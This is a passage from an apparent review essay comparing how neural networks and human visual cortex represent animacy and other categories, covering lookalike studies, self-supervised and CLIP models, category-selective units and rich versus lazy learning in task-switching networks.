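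Only the network trained to class lookalikes with animals favoured appearance. Training on shape hardly changed the result, so texture is an unlikely explanation for the networks' grouping. Training to separate animals from objects, if anything, moved the lookalikes further from the animals. Duyck and colleagues also tested a network trained on faces, one trained to recognise actions in videos, and one trained without labels, and none favoured appearance.

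The successful network has only two output units. The correlation between two patterns of two numbers can only be 1 or −1, so every distance in the output layer's RDM is either 0 or 2. The RDM therefore shows only whether the network assigned two images to the same class, and a score of 0.57 means the network learned its training task well enough to sort many new images correctly. Duyck and colleagues accept that this may seem unsurprising and describe it as a positive control, a check that such a network can learn the grouping at all. They found a weaker form of the same trend in the layer before the output, where distances can take many values.

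The comparison with the brain is more informative because the team didn't train any network on brain data. The network that grouped lookalikes with animals had a correlation of 0.18 with front VTC, compared with 0.11 for the network with the opposite training and 0.08 for the original AlexNet. A two-way division alone may therefore account for a small part of the improvement, but most of it seems to depend on whether the lookalikes are grouped with animals. The three networks' correlations with back VTC didn't differ significantly.

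CLIP was an exception. It correlated equally with both matrices, and its lookalikes were equally far from animals and from objects. Equal correlations don't establish that the lookalikes were "in the middle", as Duyck and colleagues describe them, because a network that grouped lookalikes separately from both animals and objects would also match the two matrices equally well. A caption generator based on CLIP described the cow mug as a coffee cup with a cow on it, and mentioned both an animal and an object for seven of the nine lookalikes from the 2019 study. But CLIP matched front VTC no better than the original AlexNet did.

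Duyck and colleagues conclude that explicit training on lookalikes is crucial for the human pattern. They suggest that people may acquire it in infancy, when many children see toy animals before real ones, although they note that evolution could have had the same effect by favouring people who never overlooked a predator. The evidence supports only the more modest conclusion that explicit training is one way to produce the grouping and that the other changes they tested weren't enough. CLIP lost its preference for animacy without such training, so there may be other ways.

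### Is animacy a line or a scale?

Both matrices in the lookalike studies are binary, so a dog and an ant count as equally animate. Recordings from VTC suggest a gradual transition from objects and insects through birds to mammals.

A graded matrix can represent animacy as a matter of degree. Suppose a dog has an animacy score of 1, a pigeon 0.6, an ant 0.2, and a cup, a chair and a hammer 0 each. If the distance between two images is the difference between their scores, the ant is closer to the cup (0.2) than to the dog (0.8), whereas a binary matrix predicts the reverse. For these six images, a layer that followed the graded scale exactly would correlate at only 0.46 with the binary matrix. If the three animals were all mammals with a score of 1, the same layer would fit the binary matrix perfectly. A low correlation with a binary matrix may therefore reflect the choice of animals rather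 than a weak response to animacy.

Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019), in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, investigated what produces the scale. They trained a linear classifier to separate animals from objects using VTC responses to one set of images, then applied it to responses to another set. An image's animacy score was its distance from the classifier's boundary, with positive values on the animate side. Humans had the highest scores, while reptiles and insects fell on the inanimate side on average. This measure is more like a linear probe than a comparison with an RDM.

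One explanation is visual categorizability, or how easily an animal's visual features identify it as an animal. Another is agency, which the study measured by asking people how much an animal can think and feel. The two often go together, since four-legged mammals are both easy to recognise as animals and seem relatively similar to us. But a dolphin seems to have much more agency than a trout and isn't necessarily easier to recognise as an animal.

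Thorat and colleagues chose 12 of 40 animals so that the two properties were almost unrelated. For one measure of visual categorizability, they trained a classifier on the last layer of VGG-16 and recorded how far each animal fell on the animate side. The other measure came from a visual search task like the one used for the snakes and ropes.

In 17 people, VTC's animacy scores correlated at 0.30 with agency and at 0.23 with visual categorizability, which combines the two visual measures (Kendall's tau). When the researchers controlled for the other property, the correlation fell to 0.23 for agency and 0.12 for visual categorizability. Together the two properties reached 0.37, close to the noise ceiling of 0.39, so they explain nearly all of the order in the scores that these data could reveal. The ceiling is fairly low, however, and much of the variation remains unexplained. The effect of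 visual features lay further back in the brain than that of agency.

The agency result seems to conflict with the lookalike study. Bracci and colleagues described whether an object seems alive as "close to irrelevant" to VTC, which places a cow mug near a cow even though the mug can't think or feel. The two findings are compatible if VTC responds to visual signs of agency, such as a mammal's face, which a cow mug also has. Thorat and colleagues leave this possibility open and report that features from the last layer of a convolutional network can predict the agency ratings. Bracci and colleagues similarly suggest that insects may lie far from humans in VTC because their eyes and mouths are less prominent. A test would need lookalikes of both high-agency and low-agency animals, such as a monkey-shaped mug and a beetle-shaped mug.

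### Animals and the places they live

Where category structure appears in a network also depends on what the animals are compared with. *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems* (Bracci, Mraz and colleagues, 2023) compared them with scenes. It used four images each of six kinds of animal and six kinds of scene where those animals typically live, such as polar bears and ice landscapes or gorillas and jungles. The animals had neutral backgrounds, so a picture of a polar bear contained no visible ice.

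The researchers tested four hypotheses:

- The GIST matrix compared the images' basic visual layout.
- The condition matrix grouped images of the same kind of animal or scene.
- The domain matrix separated animals from scenes.
- The co-occurrence matrix placed each animal with its own habitat.

The last two were almost unrelated (r = −0.05).

In AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, GIST fitted best in the early layers, the domain matrix in the middle to high layers, and the co-occurrence matrix in the last fully connected layers. A picture of a jungle probably raises the score for "gorilla" because many of the gorillas in ImageNet appear in front of trees. Category was most prominent before the output, whereas in the shape and category study by Zeman and colleagues it peaked in the final layer. However, that study used images of isolated objects rather than scenes.

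To test the influence of training, Bracci and colleagues trained AlexNet on images in which they controlled how often objects of the same category appeared on the same type of background. The correlation between the co-occurrence matrix and layer 7 (on a transformed scale, z) was 0.01 with no regular pairing, 0.20 when 58% of the pairings were regular, and 0.32 when all of them were. The network thus learns the association between an animal and its habitat from the training photographs. This association resembles human knowledge, and the last layers of the four networks did match people's judgments of which animals and scenes belong together, but a network can learn it without separating the animal from the background.

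In the brain data from 19 people, the domain matrix fitted best in most of the visual regions that respond to animals or scenes. The co-occurrence matrix fitted regions of the parietal and frontal lobes, which support goal-directed behaviour. This order looks much like that in the networks, but the participants were judging how well each image went with the one before it. The parietal and frontal result may therefore reflect this task, which the networks did not perform. A direct comparison across the whole brain also showed no significant difference in where the domain and co-occurrence matrices fitted.

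Bracci and colleagues say that networks have reduced "domain-specific representational richness", which refers to how images are arranged within each domain. Two brain regions can both separate animals from scenes but differ in how they arrange one animal relative to another. They measured this arrangement with two matrices. A graded animacy matrix ran from mammals through birds to small, rounded animals, and a layout matrix separated scenes a person could move through from close views of things like leaves. Animal-selective regions fitted the animacy matrix best, and two scene-selective regions fitted the layout matrix best.

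GoogLeNet trained on objects fitted the graded animacy matrix best in the same layers that separated animals from scenes. The same architecture trained to name scenes didn't fit the layout matrix at any layer. The loss of richness is therefore uneven and may result from the training task, since a network can name a beach without representing where a person could walk. Bracci and colleagues point out that their method detects the dominant dimensions of a layer, so it could have missed weaker traces of layout.

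### What carries over from neuroscience, and where the order of layers fails as a guide

The network and brain analyses in these studies use the same photographs and hypothesis matrices, so a difference in images or hypotheses can't explain a disagreement such as the one over the cow mug. Researchers also use GIST or a network's early layers to control for simple visual features, much as they use V1 in the brain.

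A standard image classifier has only one task, so it has no direct equivalent of switching between two questions in the scanner. The statistical tests in the 2019 study also differed, measuring variation across people for the brain data and shuffling the image labels for the networks. The VTC result should therefore hold for other people who see the same nine sets, but the tests give less assurance that it would hold for other lookalikes. The 2024 study extended the network tests to more images, but its comparison with VTC still used the original 27.

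Researchers also often assume that early layers correspond to early visual cortex and late layers to late visual cortex. This is roughly right. Storrs and colleagues, for example, could explain V1 with the same networks they fitted to IT by giving more weight to the earlier layers. The assumption is less accurate at the top of the network. King, Groen and colleagues (2018), in *Similarity judgments and cortical visual responses reflect different properties*, compared a network with similarity judgments and high-resolution fMRI for photographs from 48 categories of objects and scenes. The top layer best matched the judgments, while middle layers best matched high-level visual cortex. The researchers suggest that this part of the brain may perform intermediate processing, between basic visual features and the concepts that shape people's judgments.

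If the last layer of a network corresponds more closely to a judgment than to VTC, that would help explain why the layer and the judgments both place the cow mug with the mugs. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the animacy matrix fitted better than the appearance matrix in the middle layers too.

Judgments are still related to activity in visual cortex. Mur and colleagues found that human IT explained similarity judgments better than early visual cortex or a range of computational models did. *Comparing brain, human, and machine perceptual similarity of visual images* reports a smaller advantage for late visual regions, with an average correlation with human ratings of 0.36, compared with 0.28 for early regions. It used predicted rather than measured brain responses to 100 photographs. A network's match to "human vision" will therefore depend on whether researchers compare it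 with judgments or with brain activity.

Visual cortex doesn't develop in the order of a network's layers either. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, scanned awake infants as they looked at 36 pictures from 12 categories. The final analysis included 101 infants aged about two months, 44 aged about nine months, and 17 adults. The partial correlation between an animacy matrix and responses in ventral visual cortex, controlling for size, elongation, colour and compactness, was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. At every age, these responses were most similar to the deep layers of a trained AlexNet.

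A lateral object-responsive region that comes earlier in the visual pathway showed no category structure in the infants, although it did in adults. Scanner signal quality there was similar to that in early visual cortex, so poor measurement probably doesn't explain the difference. O'Doherty and colleagues conclude that categories don't develop stage by stage from the bottom of the pathway up. The order in which a network's layers process an image needn't match the order in which the brain's regions mature.

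One of the 12 categories was the rubber duck, an object that looks like an animal. At all three ages, ventral visual cortex grouped it with the animals. Three pictures of a toy are weak evidence, but the result at two months suggests the brain may not need years of experience with toy animals to group lookalikes with real animals.

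## Does category structure depend on training with category labels?

In 2014, category structure seemed to depend on training with category labels. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte concluded that deep supervised models (those trained with labels) may explain IT but unsupervised ones do not. In their study, models trained on unlabelled images lacked most of IT's category groups, while AlexNet, trained on labelled photographs, came much closer to reproducing them.

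But AlexNet was also the only deep network in the study, so either the labels or the depth could explain its success. Labels alone were not enough, because two of the shallow models trained on labelled images still fell well short. The study did not include a deep network trained without labels, which would have separated the two explanations. Human evidence also gives a reason to doubt that labels are necessary, since O'Doherty and colleagues found an animate–inanimate division in two-month-old infants, who can hardly have learned it from the names of things.

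### Two ways to train without a list of categories

Self-supervised training usually alters each photograph in several ways, for example by cropping it or shifting its colours, and teaches the network to give all versions of one photograph similar activation patterns. Most methods also teach it to give different photographs dissimilar patterns, whether they show two cats or a cat and a mug.

In image–text training, an image network and a text network are trained together on captioned photographs, so that the image network's pattern for each photograph lies close to the text network's pattern for its caption. CLIP, which Duyck and colleagues tested on the cow mug, was trained this way on image–text pairs collected from the internet.

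Many of CLIP's training captions contain words like "dog", so CLIP receives category information, although in a looser form than a fixed list of 1,000 labels. Testing whether category structure appears without any such information requires self-supervised networks.

### What a network learns by telling photographs apart

Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, trained five networks with a modified AlexNet design on ImageNet photographs without labels. Training moved the network's representations of five views of each photograph towards their average and away from those of the 4,096 most recent images. They also trained the same design on the same photographs with labels, so the two kinds of network differ in training task but not in depth or training images.

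To look for categories, they predicted each photograph's label as the most common one among its 200 nearest neighbours in the network's space, giving closer neighbours more weight. They also trained a linear classifier on the layer before the output. With 1,000 labels, guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

| Network | Nearest neighbours | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.5% | 7.2% |
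| Trained without labels | 37.3% | 37.1% |
| Trained with labels | 58.8% | 55.7% |

Networks represent photographs of the same kind of thing similarly even when the training task treats every photograph as unique. Konkle and Alvarez explain that things of the same category tend to share visual features. Training with category labels still makes this grouping a good deal stronger.

The nearest-neighbour test uses the network's own distances and fits no weights to its units, so it is closer to a comparison of RDMs than a linear probe is. But it depends only on nearby images, so a network could score perfectly even if dog images lay closer to teapot images than to cat images. The result is evidence for narrow categories but does not establish a division between animate and inanimate.

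The comparison with the brain is more relevant to that division. One fMRI image set showed eight animate and inanimate items at five orientations each, and the other showed 72 everyday objects. The researchers weighted each network's units to predict each voxel, built an RDM from the predictions and compared it with the brain's. Across 60 comparisons, the networks trained with labels never did significantly better than those trained without them after correction for multiple comparisons. In the front part of object-responsive cortex, the networks without labels explained 94% of the explainable variance for the eight items, compared with 87% for those with labels. For the 72 objects, the figures were only 32% and 28%, so both kinds of network fail to explain much of the structure in this region's responses to inanimate objects.

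When Konkle and Alvarez repeated the analysis without weighting the units, the networks were again about equal, except that the label-trained network matched the front region better for the eight items. An animate–inanimate division should matter most for this combination of region and images, so labels may make that division more prominent in a network's distances. However, the eight items also vary in orientation, and the researchers think the unweighted networks give too little prominence to brain-like information about orientation. With eight items, it is hard to tell whether animacy or orientation gives the label-trained network its advantage.

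How well a network does without labels depends on what it learns to do instead. Konkle and Alvarez describe related work by Zhuang and colleagues, who used networks to predict the responses of single neurons in monkeys. Networks trained to tell images apart predicted these responses as well as networks trained with labels. Networks trained to reconstruct images, predict the next video frame or restore colour did worse. The unsupervised models of 2014 may therefore have failed partly because of what they learned to do, as well as because they were shallow.

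### Category matrices for ImageNet and CLIP

Unlike these comparisons, *Characteristics of the emergence of category selectivity in convolutional neural networks* (Verosky and Cheung, 2024) fits a category matrix to each layer. It does this for two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet labels and one trained as part of CLIP. The grey images show animals and objects that are either round or elongated, with 12 to 16 items in each group, such as squirrel and dolphin, and 16 pictures of each item. Images with the same overall shape have comparable low-level statistics, so a network can't separate animals from objects by brightness or contrast.

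The researchers compared every layer with four hypothesis matrices, one each for category, shape, animals and objects. In both networks, shape structure appeared before category structure, which emerged towards the final layers. The match with the animal matrix began in early layers and stayed stable, whereas the match with the object matrix appeared late. A single category matrix would not have shown this difference, which suggests that the later layers mainly change how objects are grouped. This would make sense if animals share visible parts, such as heads and legs, while tools or furniture have little in common that an early layer could detect.

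Both networks distinguished animals from objects with 92% to 98% accuracy on the original images. When the images contained only coarse or only fine detail, accuracy fell to between 53% and 80% (chance is 50%), and every layer grouped the images largely by shape. The networks' category structure is therefore fragile, at least for grey images that differ from most of their training images.

The order of shape and category matches what Zeman and colleagues found in four label-trained networks and extends that finding to CLIP. But the conference abstract gives no correlations for individual layers, so we can't tell from it whether CLIP's category structure is weaker or stronger than that of ImageNet-trained networks. It also includes no self-supervised network. CLIP matched animacy less well than AlexNet did in the lookalike study, although those images were designed to set animacy against appearance.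 *Five animacy dimensions and the CLIP model explain complementary components* (Jozwik, Cichy and Kriegeskorte, 2025) reports that the animacy dimensions and CLIP each explain a part of brain responses and similarity judgments that the other doesn't. CLIP therefore seems to miss part of what animacy means to people.

### Units that prefer one category

Most of the newer evidence comes from single units. Neuroscientists find face-selective regions by showing people faces and other things in a scanner and looking for voxels that respond more to the faces. Researchers can apply the same procedure, called a functional localizer, to a network by showing it images from several categories and testing, for each unit, whether one category produces stronger responses than the others.

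Counting selective units and fitting a matrix measure different things. A layer can contain strongly selective units that hardly affect the distances between its activation patterns, like the single animal unit among a hundred units for roundness.

Conversely, a layer can match a category matrix closely even when tests of single units detect few category differences. Suppose that each of 100,000 units responds differently to animals and objects, by a fifth of its standard deviation in either direction, and varies independently otherwise. A test with 40 images per category would miss the difference in most units. But the small differences add up across the layer, and a category matrix would correlate at about 0.9 with the squared distances between the layer's responses to the images.

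In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) applied a localizer to an AlexNet trained on ImageNet without labels. They found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words in every layer. Both the share of selective units and the strength of their preference rose with depth (rank correlations with layer position were 0.81 and 0.92). In the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of the units were selective for one of the four categories. An AlexNet trained with labels also had units selective for these categories.

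An untrained network also had face units, which made up 14.6% of the same layer. Their preferences were about half as strong as those in the trained network, and disappeared when Prince and colleagues switched to a second set of images that differed in colour and content. The trained network's preferences held up on the second set. Without that test, a reader might conclude that the architecture alone produces many face units.

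The researchers also tested what the selective units do. They trained a classifier on the network's features to name the 1,000 ImageNet categories, then set the units' activations to zero and recorded how much accuracy fell for each category. Silencing the face units and silencing the scene units harmed different categories. The two patterns of loss correlated at −0.21, while the average correlation over all such pairs was 0.02. An RDM can't provide this evidence because it describes how a layer arranges images but not which units a later step depends on.

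In August 2026, Janini and Cichy reported a stricter test in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*. They examined the end of each of the four stages in eight ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet without labels. They chose candidate units with one set of images and kept only those whose preference held for two other sets. Face and scene units passed in the final stage of every network, where they made up 3.6% and 3.2% of the units. Candidates in the earlier stages and in an untrained ResNet-50 did not keep their preferences. Early layers may therefore contain fewer category units than a single localizer suggests.

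The face units also responded more to animals than to large or small objects, and the scene units responded more to large objects than to animals. Both preferences remained for "texforms", scrambled versions of the images that keep some texture and coarse form but can't be recognised by people. So an animate–inanimate preference can develop without labels, but at least part of it depends on visual features typical of animals. Janini and Cichy found the same preferences in the brain's face- and scene-selective regions, including for texforms, so these also depend at least partly on visual features.

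The face units responded more to objects in which people see an illusory face than to similar objects without one. This is compatible with the studies in which networks grouped a cow mug with other mugs, because a few per cent of the units can respond to something face-like without changing which images lie close together in the layer as a whole. The units were less like the brain's face region in other respects. Only one of the eight networks had face units that responded more to cartoon faces than to objects, and in four the face units responded more to the objects.

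### Does language add more category units?

In *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks*, Lu and Wang (2025) compared the ImageNet and CLIP versions of ResNet-50 at 17 layers. They called a unit selective if it responded significantly more to one category than to each of five others, including scrambled scenes and scrambled words. The table gives the share of selective units in the last convolutional layer.

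| Preferred category | ImageNet labels | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.20% | 3.78% |
| Bodies | 1.80% | 2.50% |
| Scenes | 0.81% | 5.98% |
| Written words | 1.34% | 2.69% |

CLIP has more selective units in every category, with by far the largest difference for scenes, but those units' preferences are weaker in many layers. Lu and Wang measured the strength of a preference as the difference between a unit's mean response to its preferred category and its mean response to the rest, divided by the sum of the two means. A unit that averages 3 for faces and 1 for everything else would score 50%.

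According to the paper's abstract, the share of selective units increases across the layers of both networks, but the detailed results show that in the ImageNet network it rises and then declines, most sharply for scenes. ImageNet labels mostly name objects, so units that respond to whole scenes may be of little use in the last layers. The share stays higher in CLIP's late layers, perhaps because captions often mention where something is happening.

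Lu and Wang attribute the differences to language. Their two networks share most of their architecture but learned from different photographs, so the images could be responsible instead. Janini and Cichy's networks help to check this because they learned from the same ImageNet photographs as Lu and Wang's labelled network, without language. At the same point in the architecture, 3.2% of their units were scene-selective, compared with 0.81% in Lu and Wang's labelled network. The two teams used different images and criteria to measure selectivity, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that training on labels may reduce the number of scene units and that a network doesn't need captions to have more of them.

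Differences in criteria also explain much of the gap between these percentages and the 35.7% that Prince and colleagues reported for AlexNet. The share of selective units is useful for comparing layers or training methods within a study, but of little use for comparing results across studies.

### Vision transformers

A unit in an early layer of a convolutional network receives input from only a small part of the image, so it can't represent a whole animal, however the network is trained. In a vision transformer, even the first layer can combine information from across the whole image. If category information still appears late in a transformer, the limited input to early units can't be the only reason.

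In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) examined four transformers with the same 12-layer design. One learned from ImageNet labels and another was CLIP. DINOv2 learned from 142 million unlabelled images through self-supervision, and the masked autoencoder (MAE) learned to fill in missing parts of images. The researchers automatically labelled each unit with a word, such as "green" or "elephant", that fits the images it responds to most. In a typical layer of 768 units, they kept roughly the 310 to 330 most reliable labels.

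In all four networks, colour was the most common kind of label in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants became the most common in the late ones. The number of different words roughly doubled from fewer than 100 in the early layers. The progression from simple features to kinds of objects and living things therefore doesn't depend on training with category labels, or on units that receive input from only a small patch of the image.

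The labelled network and DINOv2 had especially many units for natural things in their late layers, and DINOv2's object units increased steeply in the last layer, whereas MAE had the fewest different words and the most units for textures and materials. In the monkey comparison, networks trained to reconstruct images also did worse than those trained to tell images apart, although that study measured how well the networks predicted neurons' responses, not what they had learned about categories.

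These labels can't replace a category matrix. The study's group of "natural elements and organisms" includes elephants, mushrooms and plants, so it doesn't separate animate from inanimate. Each label describes only the images that activate a unit most. The method chooses labels with the help of CLIP, which may favour concepts that people mention in captions. An earlier user study found that 55% to 80% of the method's descriptions fitted.

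Two other studies compare whole patterns rather than single units. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) examined pairs of images that were similar in CLIP's patterns (above 0.8) but not in DINO's (below 0.5), and pairs for which the reverse was true. CLIP tended to group images by the type of object or by any text in the picture, even when they differed in style, while DINO grouped them by how they looked. Because the study chose only pairs on which the models disagreed, the contrast looks larger than it is for ordinary images. DINO's successor, DINOv2, does capture some broad divisions. In *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026), it passed a screen for only three of 15 image properties: animacy, real-world size, and whether a person could move through the scene. Animacy may therefore be one of the easiest properties for a network to learn without labels or captions.

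### A division that networks rediscover

A mixture-of-experts network contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that sends each image to only a few of them. The gate has to divide the images among the experts, which gives researchers another way to find a network's main divisions without proposing them in advance.

In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) trained convolutional networks of this type on 100,000 unlabelled photographs, using a self-supervised task. Each network had 4, 8 or 16 experts, two of which processed each image. Individual experts tended to receive either mostly animate or mostly inanimate images, although the training task did not involve that distinction.

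To find out whether this was an accident of one training run, the researchers trained ten copies of each network from different random starts. They built an RDM for every expert from 1,854 photographs of different objects, correlated the RDMs with one another and grouped the experts by similarity. Two groups described the experts best. One group responded most strongly to images that were mainly animate, organic and irregular in texture, and the other to images that were mainly artificial and geometric.

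This is strong evidence that the same broad division recurs across networks, but weaker evidence that the division is animacy. The team compared the experts' RDMs with each other rather than with an animate–inanimate matrix, then interpreted the groups from example images, in which animacy and texture go together. One expert seemed to prefer deer, but a more varied set of photographs showed that it preferred grainy images with fine detail. Where the gate sends an image is also a poor guide to what an expert represents. The researchers described each object by 66 visual and semantic dimensions, which earlier work had derived from millions of judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. In a four-expert network, these dimensions predicted 42% to 54% of the variance in the gate's preferences, but only 13% to 20% of the variance in how strongly the experts responded.

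Tangtartharakul and Storrs suggest that animacy is the largest source of variation in natural images, so any network that learns to tell images apart will tend to learn it. Their training collection may have exaggerated this effect, because its labelled classes are all animals or vehicles, and the division is unusually clear for a network trained mostly on these two kinds of image. They acknowledge that what the experts learn probably depends on the collection.

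### Architecture and image diet

Storrs and colleagues tested nine networks with 8 to 201 layers and found no relation between depth and match with human IT (r = −0.07 without weighting the features within layers, and 0.20 with weighting). They think the properties the networks share, such as many successive layers of local filters, matter more than their differences in architecture. However, all nine were convolutional and learned from the same labelled photographs, so the result doesn't cover transformers or other training tasks.

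To test the influence of training images, Konkle and Alvarez trained their label-free design on objects from ImageNet or a second collection, on scenes, on faces, and on a smaller and a larger mixture of all three. The correlation with the brain changed by less than 0.044 on average. The clear exception was the network trained only on faces, which did significantly worse on the eight animate and inanimate items in both the back and the front of object-responsive cortex. In the front region, however, it matched the arrangement of the 72 inanimate objects as well as the ImageNet network did.

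Part of this stability may come from the researchers' weighting of the units to fit the brain data. Weighting can compensate for a network that has useful features in the wrong proportions, and it also helped untrained networks a lot. Changing the training images could alter how prominent animals are in a network's unweighted distances without changing these scores much.

A network may not even need to see a category to develop units that prefer it. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* trained networks to predict the responses of brain regions selective for faces, words and other categories, leaving out all images of each region's preferred category. Most of the networks still preferred that category when later tested on it. The face region's responses to other images must therefore contain clues to its preference, such as stronger responses to things that share features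 with faces. But these networks learned from brain responses, so the result can't show that training on images alone would be enough.

### The comparison that is still missing

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared one animacy matrix with every layer of many differently trained networks. The 2024 lookalike study by Duyck and colleagues came close. It tested about a dozen networks, including one trained without labels, but concentrated on the last layers and on images chosen to separate animacy from appearance. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) describes a suitable collection of networks, a family of self-supervised transformers that vary systematically in architecture, training and type of image. But it compares them with recordings from the human brain, which combine category with everything else the brain represents.

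Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, used one hypothesis matrix for several network designs. They took it from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meaning, and tested three convolutional networks, two transformers and a hybrid during training. In all of them, the match with WordNet rose rapidly early in training, faster in the standard convolutional networks and the hybrid than in the transformers. However, the researchers compared the matrix with the weights that connect the last hidden layer to each label, not with responses to images. Only networks with a classifier for the labels have these weights, so the method can't show how a label-free network arranges images.

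Konkle and Alvarez's networks would be a good place to start, since they share an architecture and a set of photographs but differ in whether training used the category labels. Fitting an animate–inanimate matrix to each layer, together with matrices for shape and texture, would show how much labels add to the animate–inanimate division and in which layers.

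## How does a network that switches between two tasks arrange its stimuli?

A network that switches between tasks may have to give different answers to the same picture, as with the cat and the rope under the cues "alive" and "long". A hidden layer (any layer between the input and the output) could represent everything in the picture, with the output layer selecting what the active task requires, or it could represent only what that task requires.

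In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) wrote such possibilities down as task matrices and tested them on networks, people and monkeys. Their networks received small images of a blurry spot at one of five horizontal positions, x, and one of five vertical positions, y, which makes 25 images. Two further inputs showed which task was active. In task A the correct output was x, on a scale from −2 to 2, and in task B it was y. The 25 images and two tasks make 50 conditions, so an RDM has 1,225 separate distances.

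### Grid, orthogonal and parallel matrices

The researchers assigned each condition a point in space and used the Euclidean distances between the points as the hypothesis matrix. In the table, the last coordinate stands for the context, 0 for task A and 1 for task B.

| Matrix | Point in task A | Point in task B |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | (x, y, 0) | (x, y, 1) |
| Orthogonal | (x, 0, 0) | (0, y, 1) |
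| Parallel | (x, 0, 0) | (y, 0, 1) |

The grid keeps both positions in both tasks, so the points form two identical sheets, one above the other. The orthogonal matrix drops each task's irrelevant position, which flattens each sheet into a line. The two lines are perpendicular, one along the x axis and the other along the y axis. In the parallel matrix, the lines run in the same direction, so points with the same correct output lie directly above one another.

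In task A, the two spots at (1, −2) and (1, 2) differ only in y. They are 4 apart in the grid. The other two matrices don't use y in task A, so both spots are at (1, 0, 0) and the distance between them is 0.

This pair can't distinguish the orthogonal matrix from the parallel one, because their predictions differ only for pairs with one spot from each task. For example, the spot at (2, −2) in task A and the spot at (−2, 2) in task B both require an output of 2. In the parallel matrix only the context separates them, so they are 1 apart. In the orthogonal matrix they are at (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 1), so they are √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3 apart.

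| Pair | Grid | Orthogonal | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) in A, (1, 2) in A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −2) in A, (−2, 2) in B | 5.7 | 3 | 1 |
| (2, −2) in A, (2, −2) in B | 1 | 3 | 4.1 |

The last row shows one image in both tasks, where the correct outputs are 2 and −2. The orthogonal distance is 3 whether the two answers agree or conflict, but the parallel distance rises from 1 when they agree to 4.1 when they conflict. The two matrices differ on only 400 of the 1,225 pairs, and all 400 pair a condition from task A with one from task B, so comparing stimuli only within each task cannot show which matrix fits better.

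### Rich and lazy learning

A network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another, start out random. Their initial size has a large effect on what the hidden layer represents after training. Suppose training adds 0.5 to a weight. If the weight started at 3, most of its final value is still random, but if it started at 0.01, nearly all of it comes from training.

With large starting weights, the hidden layer mixes the inputs in many random ways before training. The network can then learn the task mainly by adjusting the weights from the hidden layer to the output, while the weights into the hidden layer hardly change; this is called lazy learning. Random mixing into many units roughly preserves the distances between inputs, so a lazy hidden layer should arrange the stimuli much as the input does and fit the grid matrix.

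With small starting weights, the hidden layer's responses are too weak at first to be of much use. The weights into it have to grow, and they do so in directions that reduce the error. This regime, called rich learning, should produce an arrangement that reflects the task. According to Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2023), in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, the error declines exponentially in lazy learning but tends to pass through plateaus in rich learning.

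Rich and lazy learning are the ends of a range, and several factors besides the size of the starting weights move a network along it. Scaling down a network's output promotes rich learning and scaling it up promotes lazy learning, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). The relative size of the weights in different layers also matters, according to *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026). In the spot task, Flesch and colleagues also pushed a network with large starting weights into the rich regime by penalising large weights during training.

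### What the hidden layer learned

The networks in the 2022 study each had a single hidden layer of 100 units. The researchers trained 30 networks at each starting scale, mixing trials of the two tasks at random. They then used regression to fit the grid, orthogonal and parallel matrices together to each hidden layer's RDM.

| | Lazy (weight scale 3.0) | Rich (weight scale 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting matrix | Grid | Orthogonal |
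| Principal components for 95% of the variance | 9 | 6 |
| Principal components needed for full accuracy | 8 | 3 |
| Learning speed | Up to ten times faster | Slower |
| Accuracy with noisy images | Lower | Higher |

The matrix results confirm the predictions. The component counts also measure how widely each network spread the information it used, which the matrices can't show. The grid and orthogonal coordinates both have three dimensions, so a layer that followed either matrix exactly would need at most three components. The rich networks came close to this, needing only three for full accuracy, while the lazy networks used many more.

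The parallel matrix fitted worst, but a network with one hidden layer may be unable to solve both tasks with a parallel arrangement. Flesch and colleagues tried to train one to do so by penalising any departure from the parallel matrix, and found no settings that worked. When they added a second hidden layer, they could produce a more parallel arrangement in that layer. The single-layer result is therefore good evidence against the grid in rich networks, but weak evidence that networks in general avoid parallel arrangements.

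The rich networks removed the irrelevant position by switching units off. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit receives +5 from the cue for task A, −5 from the cue for task B, and x from the image. In task A its total input lies between 3 and 7, so its output rises with x. In task B the total lies between −7 and −3, so the output is zero wherever the spot is. A second unit's output can fall as x rises in task A, and two more units can respond to y in these two ways in task B. The distances between the activity patterns across these four units exactly match those of an orthogonal arrangement, apart from their overall scale and a wider gap between the tasks.

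In the rich networks, up to about 60% of the hidden units were active in only one task, and the weights from the two cues tended to have opposite signs. When the researchers silenced the task-specific units, accuracy fell to about 70%, roughly what a single rule for both tasks would achieve. Silencing the units active in both tasks did not reduce accuracy.

Orthogonal arrangements may also help a network handle new inputs, although the 2022 paper leaves this open. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) tested this on a different problem, in which the correct output depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. The rich networks gave correct outputs for a region of inputs missing from their training data, but the lazy ones did not. However, *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* finds that regimes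 between rich and lazy can generalise best on some tasks, so smaller starting weights are not always better.

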